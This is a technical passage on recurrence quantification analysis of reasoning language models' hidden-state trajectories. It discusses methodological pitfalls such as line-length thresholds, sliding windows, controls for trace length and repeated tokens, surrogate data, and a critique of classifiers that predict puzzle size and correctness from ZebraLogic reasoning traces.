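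Some analysts also exclude a corridor on both sides of the main diagonal, called a Theiler window. Neighbouring states of a smooth trajectory are close simply because little time has passed between them, and *How to avoid potential pitfalls in recurrence plot based data analysis* warns that the resulting lines beside the main diagonal can make L_max almost as long as the recording. A corridor two steps wide on each side leaves the recurrence points of ABCABCABC unchanged but deletes all those of AAABBBCCC. It therefore suits a search for states that return after an absence, but a study of stalling should not use a wide corridor, because it would delete the recurrence points that stalling produces.

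### Minimum line lengths

Some short lines appear by chance. If recurrence points occurred independently at a rate r, the share of them on diagonals of at least two points would be 1 − (1 − r)². For diagonals of at least three points, it would be 1 − (1 − r)²(1 + 2r). At a recurrence rate of 10%, these shares are 19% and 2.8%, so raising the minimum length from two to three removes most of the chance lines. Kraemer and Marwan note that analysts often set the minimum for diagonals to two. Pham and colleagues use three for both diagonal and vertical lines.

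A small change in the minimum line length can have a large effect on LAM. *Recurrence quantification analysis of the period-doubling sequence* (2018) derives exact recurrence measures for an infinite sequence of two symbols. In one version of the sequence's recurrence plot, every vertical line has length 1 or 3, so LAM is the same for a minimum of 2 or 3 and drops to zero at 4.

Smooth trajectories may need a higher minimum line length, because nearly all their recurrence points lie on diagonals. In an example from *How to avoid potential pitfalls in recurrence plot based data analysis*, the Rössler system goes from chaos to periodic motion and back to chaos as its settings change, but DET stays at about 0.94. A higher minimum can reveal such differences, but it also affects ENTR. In noisy simulations by Kraemer and Marwan, it raised the ENTR of regular motion under most methods of counting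 lines, because it removed the many short lines and gave more weight to the spread of longer ones.

### Sliding windows

A single DET value for a whole trace averages over everything the model does, from reading the problem to writing the answer. To track changes within the trace, an analyst computes the measures in a sliding window. Pham and colleagues use 150-token windows and 15-token steps, which give 191 values of each measure for a 3,000-token trace.

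An analyst can make one recurrence plot of the whole trace and cut square windows out of it along the main diagonal, or make a separate plot for each segment. The two methods give identical results if they use one fixed threshold and the segments are not rescaled, but the results can differ considerably if the threshold depends on the data.

*How to avoid potential pitfalls in recurrence plot based data analysis* compares DET values from separate recurrence plots with those from windows cut from a single full plot. It uses a simulated random process of 1,000 steps and counts the nearest 10% of points as each point's neighbours. Separate plots for four segments of 250 steps give DET values of 0.62, 0.74, 0.48 and 0.79, while windows cut from the full plot give 0.81, 0.81, 0.69 and 0.95. The process follows the same rule throughout, so the variation within each set does not reflect a change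 in the rule. A similar rise or fall in DET in a reasoning trace is therefore weak evidence that the model has changed its approach.

A 150-token window cannot contain a diagonal longer than 149 points, so line lengths from windows of different sizes are not comparable.

An analyst also has to choose which token in the window to assign each value to. A value assigned to the first token depends on the next 149 tokens, so a change in DET can seem to predict an event that has already influenced it. The middle token is a reasonable choice for describing a finished trace, but a system that monitors a model during generation has to use the last token.

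### An alternative to counting lines

Marghoti, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrence Patterns Correlation*, replaced line counts with a correlation, which avoids some of these problems. In its simplest form, the analyst chooses a shift (a, b) and compares each entry of the recurrence matrix with the entry a rows down and b columns across. If r is the share of 1s in the whole matrix, the measure is the average over all such pairs of

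(R(i,j) − r)(R(i+a, j+b) − r) / (r(1 − r)).

Pairs that involve the main diagonal are excluded. The result is positive if a recurrence at one entry makes a recurrence at the other more likely than usual, and negative if it makes one less likely. A shift of (1, 1) tests for diagonal lines and a shift of (1, 0) for vertical lines. Other shifts test for patterns that DET and LAM do not measure.

This measure has no minimum length, so it can detect the short stays that LAM misses. For the vertical shift, the formula gives about 0.4 for AAABBBCCC and about −0.4 for ABCABCABC. For the diagonal shift, it gives about 0.2 for AAABBBCCC and about 0.9 for ABCABCABC. The two sequences differ clearly on both tests, although LAM computed without the main diagonal is 0 for both.

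The measure also helps with crowded plots, where many lines form by chance, because subtracting r removes much of this effect. For white noise, Marghoti and colleagues found that it gave lower values than DET and LAM at every recurrence rate. A third advantage is that comparing correlations in different directions could help to tell a retraced route from slow random drift, which can also produce a high DET. *How to avoid potential pitfalls in recurrence plot based data analysis* gives the example of a random process with a DET of 0.6. In the tests by Marghoti and colleagues, drifting random processes had similar correlations in every direction, while deterministic systems had stronger correlations along the diagonal, especially at low recurrence rates. A local version of the measure gives a value for each moment, which shows where in a recording a pattern occurs.

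Marghoti and colleagues tested the measure on noise and textbook dynamical systems, not on language models. It is also undefined for the sequence AAAAAAAAA, where r = 1 makes the formula divide by zero.

### Stereotyped and novel reasoning

Pham and colleagues interpret DET as a sign of semantic repetition, but a high or low DET does not establish whether a trace is stereotyped or novel. Suppose a model is solving a logic puzzle about the colour of a house. It proposes a colour in state A, tests it against the clues in state B, and rejects it in state C. The model goes through the sequence ABCABCABC whether it tries red, then blue, then green, or tries red three times. DET is 1 in both cases, although the model makes progress only when it tries different colours.

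In a real model, the hidden states for "red" and "blue" will differ somewhat, and the threshold determines whether they count as a match. A strict threshold may detect repetition only in the model that keeps trying red. A looser one can match steps of the same kind that use different words, but it also makes a useful routine look like a loop. Computing DET at both thresholds might help separate the two cases.

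Good reasoning is sometimes very repetitive. One way to prove that no square number ends in 7 is to square each digit from 0 to 9 and check the last digits, which are 0, 1, 4, 9, 6, 5, 6, 9, 4 and 1. The ten steps are nearly identical, but the proof needs all of them. *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025), which represents the model's state at each point in the text by its next-token probabilities, points out that if two states are close, the text between them could in theory be left out without much effect on the text that follows. Leaving out one of the ten steps might likewise barely change the wording of the rest, but the proof would be incomplete.

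Repetition can also come from the layout of an answer. A numbered list brings the model back to similar states at each new item, whatever the items contain, and Jaca and colleagues saw regular stripes when their model used such templates. The problem is worse for single tokens. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that changes in the hidden state from one token to the next mainly reflect syntax, while the far larger changes from one sentence to the next reflect shifts in meaning. A diagonal of three tokens may reflect only a repeated grammatical construction.

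*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026), which studies models that repeatedly process their own output, warns that a cluster of states that looks stable may be a product of the prompt template or random sampling. One way to check is to ask the model for the same reasoning in a different format. If DET falls sharply, much of the original value probably came from the format.

Researchers disagree on whether structured recurrence is a bad sign. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) studied groups of three AI agents whose only memory between turns was their messages and a shared store of text. The stored text gradually decayed, and the system deleted it after about 16 rounds. Over 100 rounds, the agents' texts still showed structured returns across spans longer than those 16 rounds. Jones and Hauert measured these returns in embeddings of the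 text, not in hidden states, and interpreted them as coherence because the agents had to keep rereading and rewriting their shared themes to preserve them. Pham and colleagues would interpret similar patterns within a reasoning trace as repetition.

Low recurrence is just as ambiguous. A trace may rarely return to earlier states because each step brings in a new idea, or because the text has stopped making sense. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) varied the sampling temperature of GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models. Low temperatures led to repetition and high ones to incoherence, so reducing repetition helped only up to a point. Coherent text appeared only in a narrow band between them, and for some prompts at no temperature. Farid also tested a small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, on school-level maths problems with a fixed token budget.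 Accuracy was highest at a temperature of 0.6. At lower temperatures, the model kept reworking the same step until the budget ran out.

A recurrence matrix compares a trace only with itself, so it cannot show whether the trace is novel compared with other traces. If a model goes through the states ABCDEFGHI on every problem, each trace has no recurrences, yet the model's reasoning is completely stereotyped. A cross recurrence plot can reveal this by comparing two trajectories x and y. It has a 1 wherever d(x_i, y_j) is below the threshold, and a long diagonal means that both trajectories follow the same route. The two traces should come from the same model and layer, because distances between different models' hidden states have no clear meaning. Even this comparison cannot show that an idea is new to the model, because the model may have learned it in training.

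To decide whether reasoning is stereotyped or novel, an analyst needs to know where the returns are and also what the model is doing when it returns. The text can show this, and so can labels for groups of hidden states. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) compresses the hidden states of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, as it solves maths problems. It sorts them into 64 clusters, merges those into 12 groups, and has another language model name and describe each group. This gives a readable sequence of reasoning phases, whereas clustering the original hidden states directly gave a sequence that switched between groups too often to be useful. Such labels could show that a diagonal joins two rounds of checking, but only the text shows whether the model checked the same thing twice.

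The analyst also needs a measure of progress. In a logic puzzle, this could be the number of possibilities the model has correctly ruled out, which grows with each pass of a routine but stays the same in a loop. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* recommends measuring step sizes and directions. These would show whether the hidden state is moving, but it can move a long way without the model getting closer to a solution.

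Judging correctness also requires information from outside the trajectory, and a correct final answer is not enough to classify the reasoning. A model can repeat itself for thousands of tokens and then guess correctly, or try an original approach that fails. Checking individual steps is more informative because it shows whether a repeated step contributed to the solution and whether a new one was valid.

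## Controls for trace length, repeated tokens and chance

Two groups of reasoning traces can differ in determinism (DET) or laminarity (LAM) because of factors unrelated to how the model reasons. The traces in one group may be longer or use fewer different words. Some lines form by chance in any recurrence plot, and the edges of the plot cut others short. An analyst has to rule out these explanations before treating a recurrence measure as evidence about reasoning.

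### Why longer paths look less direct

Reasoning models usually write more on harder problems. Any measure that changes with length will therefore also change with difficulty, even if the model reasons in the same way throughout. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, studied this effect in hidden-state trajectories. Their main measure was directness:

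D = ‖h_T − h_0‖ / Σ_{t=1}^{T} ‖h_t − h_{t−1}‖

D is the net displacement, the straight-line distance from the first state to the last, divided by the path length, the total distance travelled. It is 1 for a straight path and 0 for a path that ends where it began.

A random walk shows why D depends on length. Suppose every step has length s and a random direction. After T steps the path length is sT, but the steps partly cancel, so the walk typically ends about s√T from its start. D is therefore about 1/√T, which is 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000, even though the rule for choosing each step stays the same.

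The effect may be stronger for hidden states because, as Jaca and colleagues point out, normalisation keeps them within bounds. If a trajectory jumped at random between points in a fixed region of a high-dimensional space, nearly all pairs of states would be the same distance apart, including the first and last. The path length would still grow with every step, so D would be about 1/T.

### Difficulty and directness on 1,500 problems

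Gjølbye and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families, with two of the reasoning models sharing a baseline. The test set had 500 competitive programming problems, 500 mathematics problems and 500 satisfiability puzzles, which ask whether any assignment of true and false meets a list of conditions. Each model attempted each problem five times at a temperature of 0.6. They saved the hidden states at five layers for every tenth token before the final answer.

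To put difficulty on a continuous scale, they used the Rasch model from educational testing. If model j has ability θ_j and problem i has difficulty b_i, the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^{−(θ_j − b_i)}). They estimated the difficulties separately for each domain, using the results of 32 models.

For each model and layer, they then fitted the regression

D_i = β_0 + β_1 log N_i + e_i

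where D_i is the average directness on problem i and N_i is the average number of tokens. The residual e_i is the part of directness that the fitted line does not explain. Finally, they computed the rank correlation between e_i and the difficulty b_i. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if they are exactly opposite.

Before correcting for trace length, the median correlation between problem difficulty and path directness for reasoning models in programming was −0.73, so harder problems seemed to produce much more roundabout paths. After the correction, it was +0.41, meaning that harder problems produced more direct paths than their length predicted.

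| Median correlation after length correction | Reasoning models | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Gjølbye and colleagues describe a change of sign in all three domains, although the corrected values in mathematics are close to zero. Reasoning models differ clearly from baselines only in programming. In satisfiability, both groups have almost the same correlation, so reasoning training cannot produce it there.

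The need for a correction is better established than the size of the corrected effect. Replacing log N with 1/√N gave results close to the main ones (rank correlation 0.96). Regressing log D on log N gave results unrelated to them (−0.003), and comparing traces within bins of similar length gave results that tended to run in the opposite direction (−0.62). The gap between reasoning models and baselines in programming appeared with all four methods, but its size varied. For a second measure, the variability of the path's curvature, the median correlation with difficulty in programming ranged from −0.50 to −0.02 across methods.

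The random walk shows that correcting for length with the wrong formula can leave a length effect behind. For walks of 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 steps, D is about 0.032, 0.016 and 0.008. A straight line fitted to D against log N leaves residuals of about +0.0013, −0.0026 and +0.0013, so the longest walks seem more direct than expected, although every step was random. If most of the hard problems have very long traces, these residuals can correlate positively with difficulty.

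Gjølbye and colleagues also shuffled the difficulty values among the problems. For reasoning models in programming, the real correlations were far outside the usual range for shuffled data. This makes a chance association unlikely, but the test cannot detect a leftover length effect, because shuffling also breaks the link between difficulty and length. A stricter check would keep the real difficulties, replace each trace with a random walk of the same length and repeat the whole analysis, so that any remaining correlation would come from the method.

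The cause of the corrected correlation is unknown. In one reasoning model, the researchers removed the directions in the hidden states from which a linear model could predict difficulty. The correlation in programming barely changed, from 0.4829 to 0.4828. The correlation tended to accompany changes of strategy and expressions of doubt in the text, but both come from the same traces, so this does not show which causes the other.

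### How length affects recurrence measures

Gjølbye and colleagues found that trace length affects two estimates of a trajectory's dimension. For reasoning models in programming, the correlation between difficulty and the number of principal components needed to capture 90% of the variance fell from +0.65 to +0.18 after correcting for length. The study did not test DET, LAM or any other recurrence measure, but recurrence measures probably depend on length too.

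Drift is one reason the recurrence rate can fall as a trace gets longer. Marwan and Kurths (2002), in *Nonlinear analysis of bivariate data with cross recurrence plots*, note that even a simple drift makes a recurrence plot paler away from the main diagonal. Suppose a model's states recur only within 100 tokens of each other, and a fifth of the pairs within that range are close enough to count as recurrences under a fixed threshold. The recurrence rate is then 3.8% for a trace of 1,000 tokens and 0.4% for one of 10,000, although the model behaves the same way throughout.

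Fixing the recurrence rate at 10% creates another problem, because DET then measures something different in the two traces. Pairs within 100 tokens of each other make up 19% of all pairs in the shorter trace but only 2% in the longer one. At least four fifths of the longer trace's recurrence points must therefore come from states more than 100 tokens apart, even though such states are never actually close in this example.

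The longest diagonal also grows with trace length, because a larger plot has more places where a long line can form by chance. If recurrence points fall at random at a rate of 10%, the longest diagonal is about 6 points in a trace of 1,000 tokens and about 8 in one of 10,000.

Fixed-size windows, such as the 150-token windows that Pham and colleagues use, keep the plots the same size, but trace length can still affect a summary of those windows. A 3,000-token trace has 191 windows and a 30,000-token trace has 1,991, so the longer trace will tend to have a higher maximum DET even if nothing else differs. The average over windows is safer, but checking may take up a larger share of the windows in a long trace than in a short one.

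An analyst can apply the same kind of regression to DET or LAM, or compare traces of similar length. Cutting all traces to the same length is simpler, but it compares the opening of a long argument with the whole of a short one. An analyst can also test whether recurrence measures improve a prediction that already uses length, as Pham and colleagues did on logic puzzles.

Correcting for length can also remove a real effect, because a model stuck in a loop writes longer traces. If every long trace in a sample contains a loop, the regression will attribute the high DET of those traces to their length. Gjølbye and colleagues recommend reporting both raw and corrected values, and checking whether the corrected values still depend on length.

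### Separating repeated states from repeated words

Hidden states can be close simply because the model produced the same token twice. In the first layer of the model that Jaca and colleagues studied, repeated tokens gave identical vectors and different tokens gave nearly perpendicular ones. A strict recurrence plot of that layer therefore shows little more than which tokens repeat. Later layers mix in context but may still keep much of this pattern.

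The natural control is a second matrix that uses only the text:

I(i,j) = 1 if tokens i and j are identical, and I(i,j) = 0 otherwise.

If the hidden-state matrix and the token-identity matrix have nearly the same diagonals, the hidden-state matrix provides no information beyond a count of repeated phrases. The recurrence rate of the token-identity matrix is roughly the sum of the squared token frequencies. A token that makes up 5% of the text contributes 0.25 percentage points, so a few very common tokens can account for much of the rate.

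At the last layer, two states may also be close because the same token comes next, even if the current tokens differ. Shifting the token-identity matrix by one place along both axes tests for this.

A diagonal of m points in the token-identity matrix is a block of m tokens that occurs twice. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) counts repeated blocks of every length in the novel *The Hermit of Far End* and in a shuffled version. The counts for the shuffled text were much like those for a series of independent draws, while the counts for the original followed a very different curve. The same counts differ systematically between human writing and text from GPT models. A difference in DET between two models may therefore reflect repetition already visible in the text.

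Deleting every recurrence point where the tokens match to isolate the contribution of the hidden states breaks up the lines an analyst most wants to find. Suppose a model writes "try red in house two" and later "test blue at house four", and all five pairs of states are close, forming a diagonal of five points. Only "house" is an exact repeat. Deleting that point leaves lines of three points and one point, and a minimum length of four would exclude both.

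It is better to keep each diagonal whole and record the share of its points that are exact token matches, which is one fifth in this example. If the share is near 1, the diagonal is a repeated phrase. A diagonal with a low share may be a return to the same kind of step in new words or only a repeated grammatical pattern, so the analyst still has to read the two passages.

### What surrogate data can test

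Surrogate data are artificial sequences that keep some properties of the real data and destroy others. In the test Tan and colleagues describe, the analyst states a null hypothesis, a simple explanation that the data might fit, and generates many surrogates consistent with it. The analyst then computes the same measure for the real data and every surrogate, and rejects the null hypothesis if the real value lies far outside the range of the surrogates. With 99 surrogates, the real value has a 1% chance of being the highest if the null hypothesis is true. A value inside the range means either that the simple explanation is adequate or that the measure cannot detect the difference.

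| Surrogate | What it keeps | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled states | All the states and the distances between them | The states come in no particular order |
| Shuffled sentences | The order of states within each sentence | The order of the sentences does not matter |
| Phase-randomised series | The strength of each frequency | The series is random noise passed through a linear filter |
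| Small shuffle | Slow trends | There is no short-term order |

An analyst can shuffle the tokens of a trace by putting the saved hidden states in a random order, or by shuffling the text and running it through the model again. The second method produces new hidden states because the shuffled text is nonsense, so any change in DET could come from those new states instead of the lost order. Shuffling the saved states avoids this problem and takes little compute, since the program only has to rearrange the rows and columns of the distance table.

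Shuffling the states leaves the recurrence rate unchanged but breaks up the diagonals, so DET should fall to its chance level. Jones and Hauert used a recurrence rate of 10% and a minimum length of two, which give a chance level of 19%, so a substantial part of any DET value in their study could arise by chance. They also compared their agents' texts with published literature and with unsolicited manuscripts sent to publishers. A human baseline like this shows whether a value that is unusual for random order is also unusual for written text.

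The shuffled baseline matters more for laminarity than for DET, because hubs, the states that lie close to very many others, produce vertical lines whatever the order of the states. The LAM of the shuffled trace measures how much laminarity the hubs produce without the trajectory lingering.

Nearly every real text will pass this shuffling test, because grammar alone constrains word order. *How to avoid potential pitfalls in recurrence plot based data analysis* warns that plain shuffling only destroys correlations and cannot support a claim of chaos. A random process in which each value depends partly on previous ones would also pass.

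Shuffling whole sentences keeps the grammar but removes the order of the argument. *A Zipf-preserving, long-range correlated surrogate for written language and other symbolic sequences* (Montemurro and Degli Esposti, 2026) reviews how different kinds of shuffling affect long-range correlations in text. The usual measure is an exponent that is 0.5 when distant words are unrelated and about 0.6 to 0.8 in real texts. Shuffling the words lowers it to about 0.5. Shuffling the sentences also lowers it substantially, so part of the long-range structure comes from sentence order.

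DET is a poor choice for this test. Suppose a model writes a paragraph of four 20-token sentences and later repeats it exactly. The recurrence plot has a diagonal of 80 points. Shuffling the sentences usually splits it into four diagonals of 20 points, which are still long enough to count, so DET hardly changes. The length of the longest diagonal is a better measure here because it falls from 80 to 20.

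A Fourier transform breaks a series into waves of different frequencies, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (where its peaks fall). Randomising the phases and adding the waves back together gives a phase-randomised surrogate. This new series has the same autocorrelation as the original, meaning that the linear relationship between each value and earlier values is just as strong. If DET is higher in the real series than in such surrogates, linear correlation and random noise are not enough to explain the real series' DET.

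Phase randomisation was designed for a single series of numbers, but hidden states have thousands of coordinates. The analyst should use the same random phases for every coordinate, since separate ones would destroy the correlations between coordinates and change the distances. Randomising the phases also spreads the spikes that some coordinates show at full stops across the whole series, so the real trace would differ from its surrogates merely because it contains full stops. An amplitude-adjusted version restores each coordinate's original values, although Tan and colleagues note that this alters the spectrum slightly and that repeated adjustment is needed to reduce the error.

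The Fourier method also works badly when a series ends far from where it began, as a reasoning trace usually does. The small shuffle suits such data better. It adds a random number to each state's position in time and then sorts the states by their new positions, so each one moves only a short way. This scrambles the order of neighbouring tokens but preserves the slow drift from problem to answer.

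**One test combines two controls.** In *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation*, from later in 2026, Degli Esposti and Montemurro tested 28 literary and scientific texts against two surrogates. They replaced each word with a fixed vector and found the 20 directions in which each text's vectors varied most. For each direction, they marked the 5% of words that lay furthest along it and measured how much the gaps between those words varied. Large variation means related words come in bursts.

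One surrogate was a plain word shuffle. The other kept the word frequencies and matched the long-range correlation exponent of the original text. Every original text was burstier than both of its surrogates in every direction, and the two surrogates were indistinguishable from each other. Long-range correlation between common and rare words is therefore not enough to explain why related words cluster. The texts were written by humans and the word vectors were fixed, so the result does not directly apply to reasoning traces, but the same two controls would work for them.

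The study also shows why surrogates need checking after every processing step. Degli Esposti and Montemurro removed the most common words before measuring burstiness, and in 22 of the 28 texts this weakened the long-range correlation more in the surrogate than in the original. They therefore built another surrogate that matched the original after the removal. Similarly, an analyst who averages hidden states over overlapping windows has to shuffle before averaging. Otherwise the real trajectory will look smoother than its surrogates just because its neighbouring windows share tokens.

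### Lines that the edge cuts short

The edges of a recurrence plot cut some diagonal lines short, so even a perfect loop can have a high line-length entropy (ENTR). Kraemer and Marwan explain that this also biases the average line length but has little effect on determinism (DET), which depends on whether a point lies on a line, not on how long the line is.

Small windows worsen the bias that arises when the window's edges cut diagonals short. In a 150-token window, a diagonal that compares states 100 tokens apart has room for only 50 points. Surrogates do not correct this bias, even in windows of the same size, because it affects the real data much more. A loop produces many long diagonals that run into the edges, while a shuffled trace produces almost none.

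One correction discards every diagonal that touches an edge, but this leaves a perfect loop with no lines, so its ENTR is undefined. Another gives all such diagonals the length of the main diagonal, which works for loops but can make ENTR too low for irregular motion in a small window. A third keeps only the longest of these diagonals and avoids both problems. A fourth cuts a square out of the full plot at 45 degrees, so that the diagonals run parallel to two of its sides and all have the same maximum length. If this square has to fit inside the original window, it contains only half as many entries as the window.

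For smooth trajectories, thick bands of neighbouring diagonals distort ENTR more than the edges of the recurrence plot do. Hidden states averaged over overlapping windows are particularly prone to this. Thinning each band to its longest line worked well in Kraemer and Marwan's simulations, even with added noise.

Sliding windows also make chance variation look like a trend. With 150-token windows and 15-token steps, neighbouring windows share 90% of their tokens, so a random rise in DET will persist over several windows. A 3,000-token trace has 191 such windows, but only 20 that do not overlap. If the analyst tests all 191 at the 5% level, about ten will appear significant by chance. *How to avoid potential pitfalls in recurrence plot based data analysis* recommends showing confidence intervals, which an analyst can estimate by repeatedly resampling the lines in the plot. In the paper's example,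 a random process whose rule does not change, the intervals show that apparent swings in DET and LAM are not significant.

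## Predicting puzzle size and correctness from reasoning traces

*Is my model “mind blurting”?* contains the most direct test so far of whether recurrence measures provide information about reasoning that trace length does not. Pham and colleagues collected 3,600 reasoning traces from one model as it worked on logic puzzles, and trained classifiers to predict each puzzle's size and whether the answer was correct. Classifiers using recurrence features identified puzzle size more often than those using length, and predicted correctness about as well. The gain on puzzle size is probably real, but it may come from the layout of the puzzles rather than from how the model reasons.

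### ZebraLogic puzzles

*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,000 logic grid puzzles. Each puzzle has N houses in a row and M attributes, such as the occupant's name, drink and hobby. Each attribute has N possible values, one for each house, and the solver has to work out which value belongs to which house. A clue might be that Arnold is not in the first house, or that the person who loves cooking lives directly to the left of the person who likes milk. To make a puzzle, a program fills in a random solution, generates clues that fit it, and removes clues as long as the remaining ones still allow only one solution.

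A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has a search space of (N!)^M arrangements before any clues are used, because each attribute can be arranged in N! ways. The benchmark has 40 puzzles in each of 25 sizes (N×M), from 2×2 to 6×6. Accuracy falls steeply as the search space grows. In early 2025, OpenAI's o1, the best model that Lin and colleagues tested, solved 97.2% of puzzles with fewer than 1,000 arrangements and 42.5% of those with at least 10 billion.

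Pham and colleagues used all 40 puzzles in each of nine sizes. For each puzzle, they generated ten traces at a temperature of 0.6 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its much larger R1. This gave them 400 traces per size.

| Grid size | Possible arrangements | Correct traces out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 2×3 | 8 | 375 |
| 2×4 | 16 | 315 |
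| 2×5 | 32 | 253 |
| 3×2 | 36 | 343 |
| 3×3 | 216 | 221 |
| 3×4 | 1,296 | 124 |
| 4×3 | 13,824 | 90 |
| 5×2 | 14,400 | 84 |
| 4×4 | 331,776 | 9 |

In all, 1,814 traces were correct and 1,786 were not. Pham and colleagues chose the sizes partly to get this balance, since the model almost never solves the largest puzzles. The size of the search space is only a rough guide to difficulty. The model solved 63% of the 2×5 puzzles and 86% of the 3×2 puzzles, although the two sizes have almost the same number of arrangements.

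### Twelve numbers for each trace

Using last-layer states, cosine distance and a 10% threshold, Pham and colleagues computed three sets of features from each trace:

- the number of tokens in the trace
- determinism (DET), laminarity (LAM) and line-length entropy (ENTR) for the whole trace
- the same three measures in windows of 150 tokens, advancing 15 tokens at a time

Each measure gives a series of values, one per window. The four summaries of each series are its mean, its standard deviation, the slope of a straight line fitted to it, and an exponent from detrended fluctuation analysis (DFA). The three series therefore give twelve features.

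DFA measures how far fluctuations in a series persist. Peng and colleagues introduced it in 1994, in a paper on DNA. For a series x_1, x_2, …, x_K with mean x̄, it works as follows:

1. Form the running total Y(k) = Σ_{i=1}^{k} (x_i − x̄).
2. Cut Y into boxes of n points and fit a straight line to each box.
3. Compute F(n), the root-mean-square distance between Y and the fitted lines.
4. Repeat for several values of n. If F(n) grows roughly as n^α, then α is the slope of log F(n) against log n.

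According to *Markers of criticality in phase synchronisation* (2014), α is 0.5 for white noise, 1 for pink noise (in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones) and 1.5 for Brownian motion. An α below 0.5 means that high values in the series tend to precede low ones. For a series of LAM values, a high α would suggest that lingering comes in long spells.

Pham and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier, logistic regression and a random forest. Logistic regression classifies a trace using a weighted sum of its features. The random forest combines the votes of 100 decision trees, each of which sorts traces by whether certain features exceed certain values. The researchers divided the puzzles into eight groups, trained on seven and tested on the eighth, and rotated until every group had been the test set. They kept all ten traces of a puzzle in the same group, so a classifier could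 not succeed by recognising a puzzle from training.

### What the classifiers predicted

| Features | Classifier | Grid size | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Either | 28.97% | 85.58% |
| Whole-trace recurrence | Random forest | 16.81% | 55.03% |
| Windowed recurrence | Logistic regression | 29.50% | 81.19% |
| Windowed recurrence | Random forest | 36.94% | 85.00% |

Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time for grid size and about 50% for correctness. The random forest with windowed features predicted grid size correctly for about 290 more of the 3,600 traces than length did. Length worked well only for the easiest and hardest sizes, while the windowed features were more evenly accurate across the nine sizes. In predicting correctness, length and windowed recurrence did not differ significantly in most test groups.

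To find which features mattered for predicting grid size, Pham and colleagues shuffled one feature at a time among the test traces and measured how much accuracy fell. The standard deviation of DET mattered most. The DFA exponent and slope of LAM also ranked high, while the mean of LAM mattered less.

Pham and colleagues infer that a complex puzzle makes the model alternate between periods with and without structured repetition. They interpret the DFA exponent as evidence that stalling depends on states hundreds of tokens earlier. They also interpret the slope of LAM as an acceleration of stalling, but a positive slope means only that LAM rises over the trace. They attribute the poor result for whole-trace recurrence to its averaging over the different phases of a trace.

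The paper also suggests that recurrence measures could signal when a reasoning model should stop or backtrack. The experiment did not test this, because it used features of finished traces. The limitations listed in the paper include the amount of computation required, the need for access to hidden states, and the use of one model family and one narrow kind of task.

### How strong is the comparison with length?

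The recurrence classifier uses twelve features, while the length classifier uses one. With logistic regression, the twelve features beat length by only half a percentage point, while results varied by three to four points between test groups. The gain therefore depends on using a random forest. Pham and colleagues take this as a sign that determinism and laminarity interact non-linearly. However, a random forest can also gain from a single feature with a non-linear effect, so the result does not establish an interaction.

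If the other features only restate a trace's length, a classifier that uses them can't beat the best possible rule based on length alone. So if the length classifier's 28.97% is close to that limit, the windowed features must contain information beyond length. But the length classifier may fall short of the limit, because a forest with one feature and fully grown trees nearly copies the label of the training trace closest in length. Suppose that 40% of the traces near a certain length come from one grid size and 30% from each of two others. Always predicting the most common size would be right 40% of the time, but copying the label of a random neighbour would be right only 34% of the time. A stronger baseline would group traces into ranges of length and predict the most common size in each range.

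Pham and colleagues report no model that combines length with the recurrence features, so their results do not show how much those features improve prediction beyond length alone. Comparing a classifier trained on length with one trained on both would be more informative.

Another problem is that the significance test assumes the traces are independent, but ten of them come from each puzzle. Pham and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the traces that exactly one of two classifiers gets right. If the first classifier alone gets b traces right and the second alone gets c right, the statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c). They found a significant gain in seven of the eight test groups.

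A hypothetical example shows how much the dependence between traces of the same puzzle could matter. Each test group has about 45 puzzles and 450 traces. Suppose that only the recurrence classifier is right on 96 traces and only the length classifier on 60, a difference of 8% of the group. The statistic is 8.3, with a p-value of about 0.004. If all ten traces of a puzzle always had the same outcome, there would be only 45 independent observations, and the statistic would drop to 0.8, far from significant. Under the same extreme assumption, pooling all eight groups gives a statistic of 6.6 and a p-value of about 0.01. So the gain is unlikely to be pure chance, but the evidence within each group is weaker than the reported p-values suggest. Resampling whole puzzles would give a fairer estimate. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) resamples whole questions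 for this reason.

### Length inside the windowed features

Some of the windowed features probably contain information about trace length. A trace of 1,500 tokens has 91 windows and one of 3,000 tokens has 191. If LAM rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.5 in both, the slope is about 0.0022 per window in the shorter trace and 0.0011 in the longer one, so a classifier could tell them apart by slope alone. Expressing the slope per whole trace instead of per window would avoid this.

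The DFA exponent has a more serious problem, because the overlap between windows can inflate it. Neighbouring windows share 135 of their 150 tokens, and two windows share some tokens unless they are at least ten steps apart. Suppose a trace has no memory, and the LAM of each window is the average of ten independent random numbers, one for each 15-token block. Moving the window forward one step replaces one of the ten numbers, so the series changes in small random steps and behaves exactly like a random walk in boxes of up to ten windows. DFA would give an exponent of about 1.5 in those boxes, although the underlying numbers are white noise with an exponent of 0.5. The exponent would approach 0.5 only in much larger boxes.

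Short traces are too short for such boxes. *Effect of Trends on Detrended Fluctuation Analysis* puts the largest usable box at about a tenth of the series. A trace of 91 windows therefore allows boxes of up to 9 points, all within the range of overlap, while a trace of 191 windows allows boxes of up to 19 points, some of them beyond it. Two memoryless traces could have different exponents just because one is longer.

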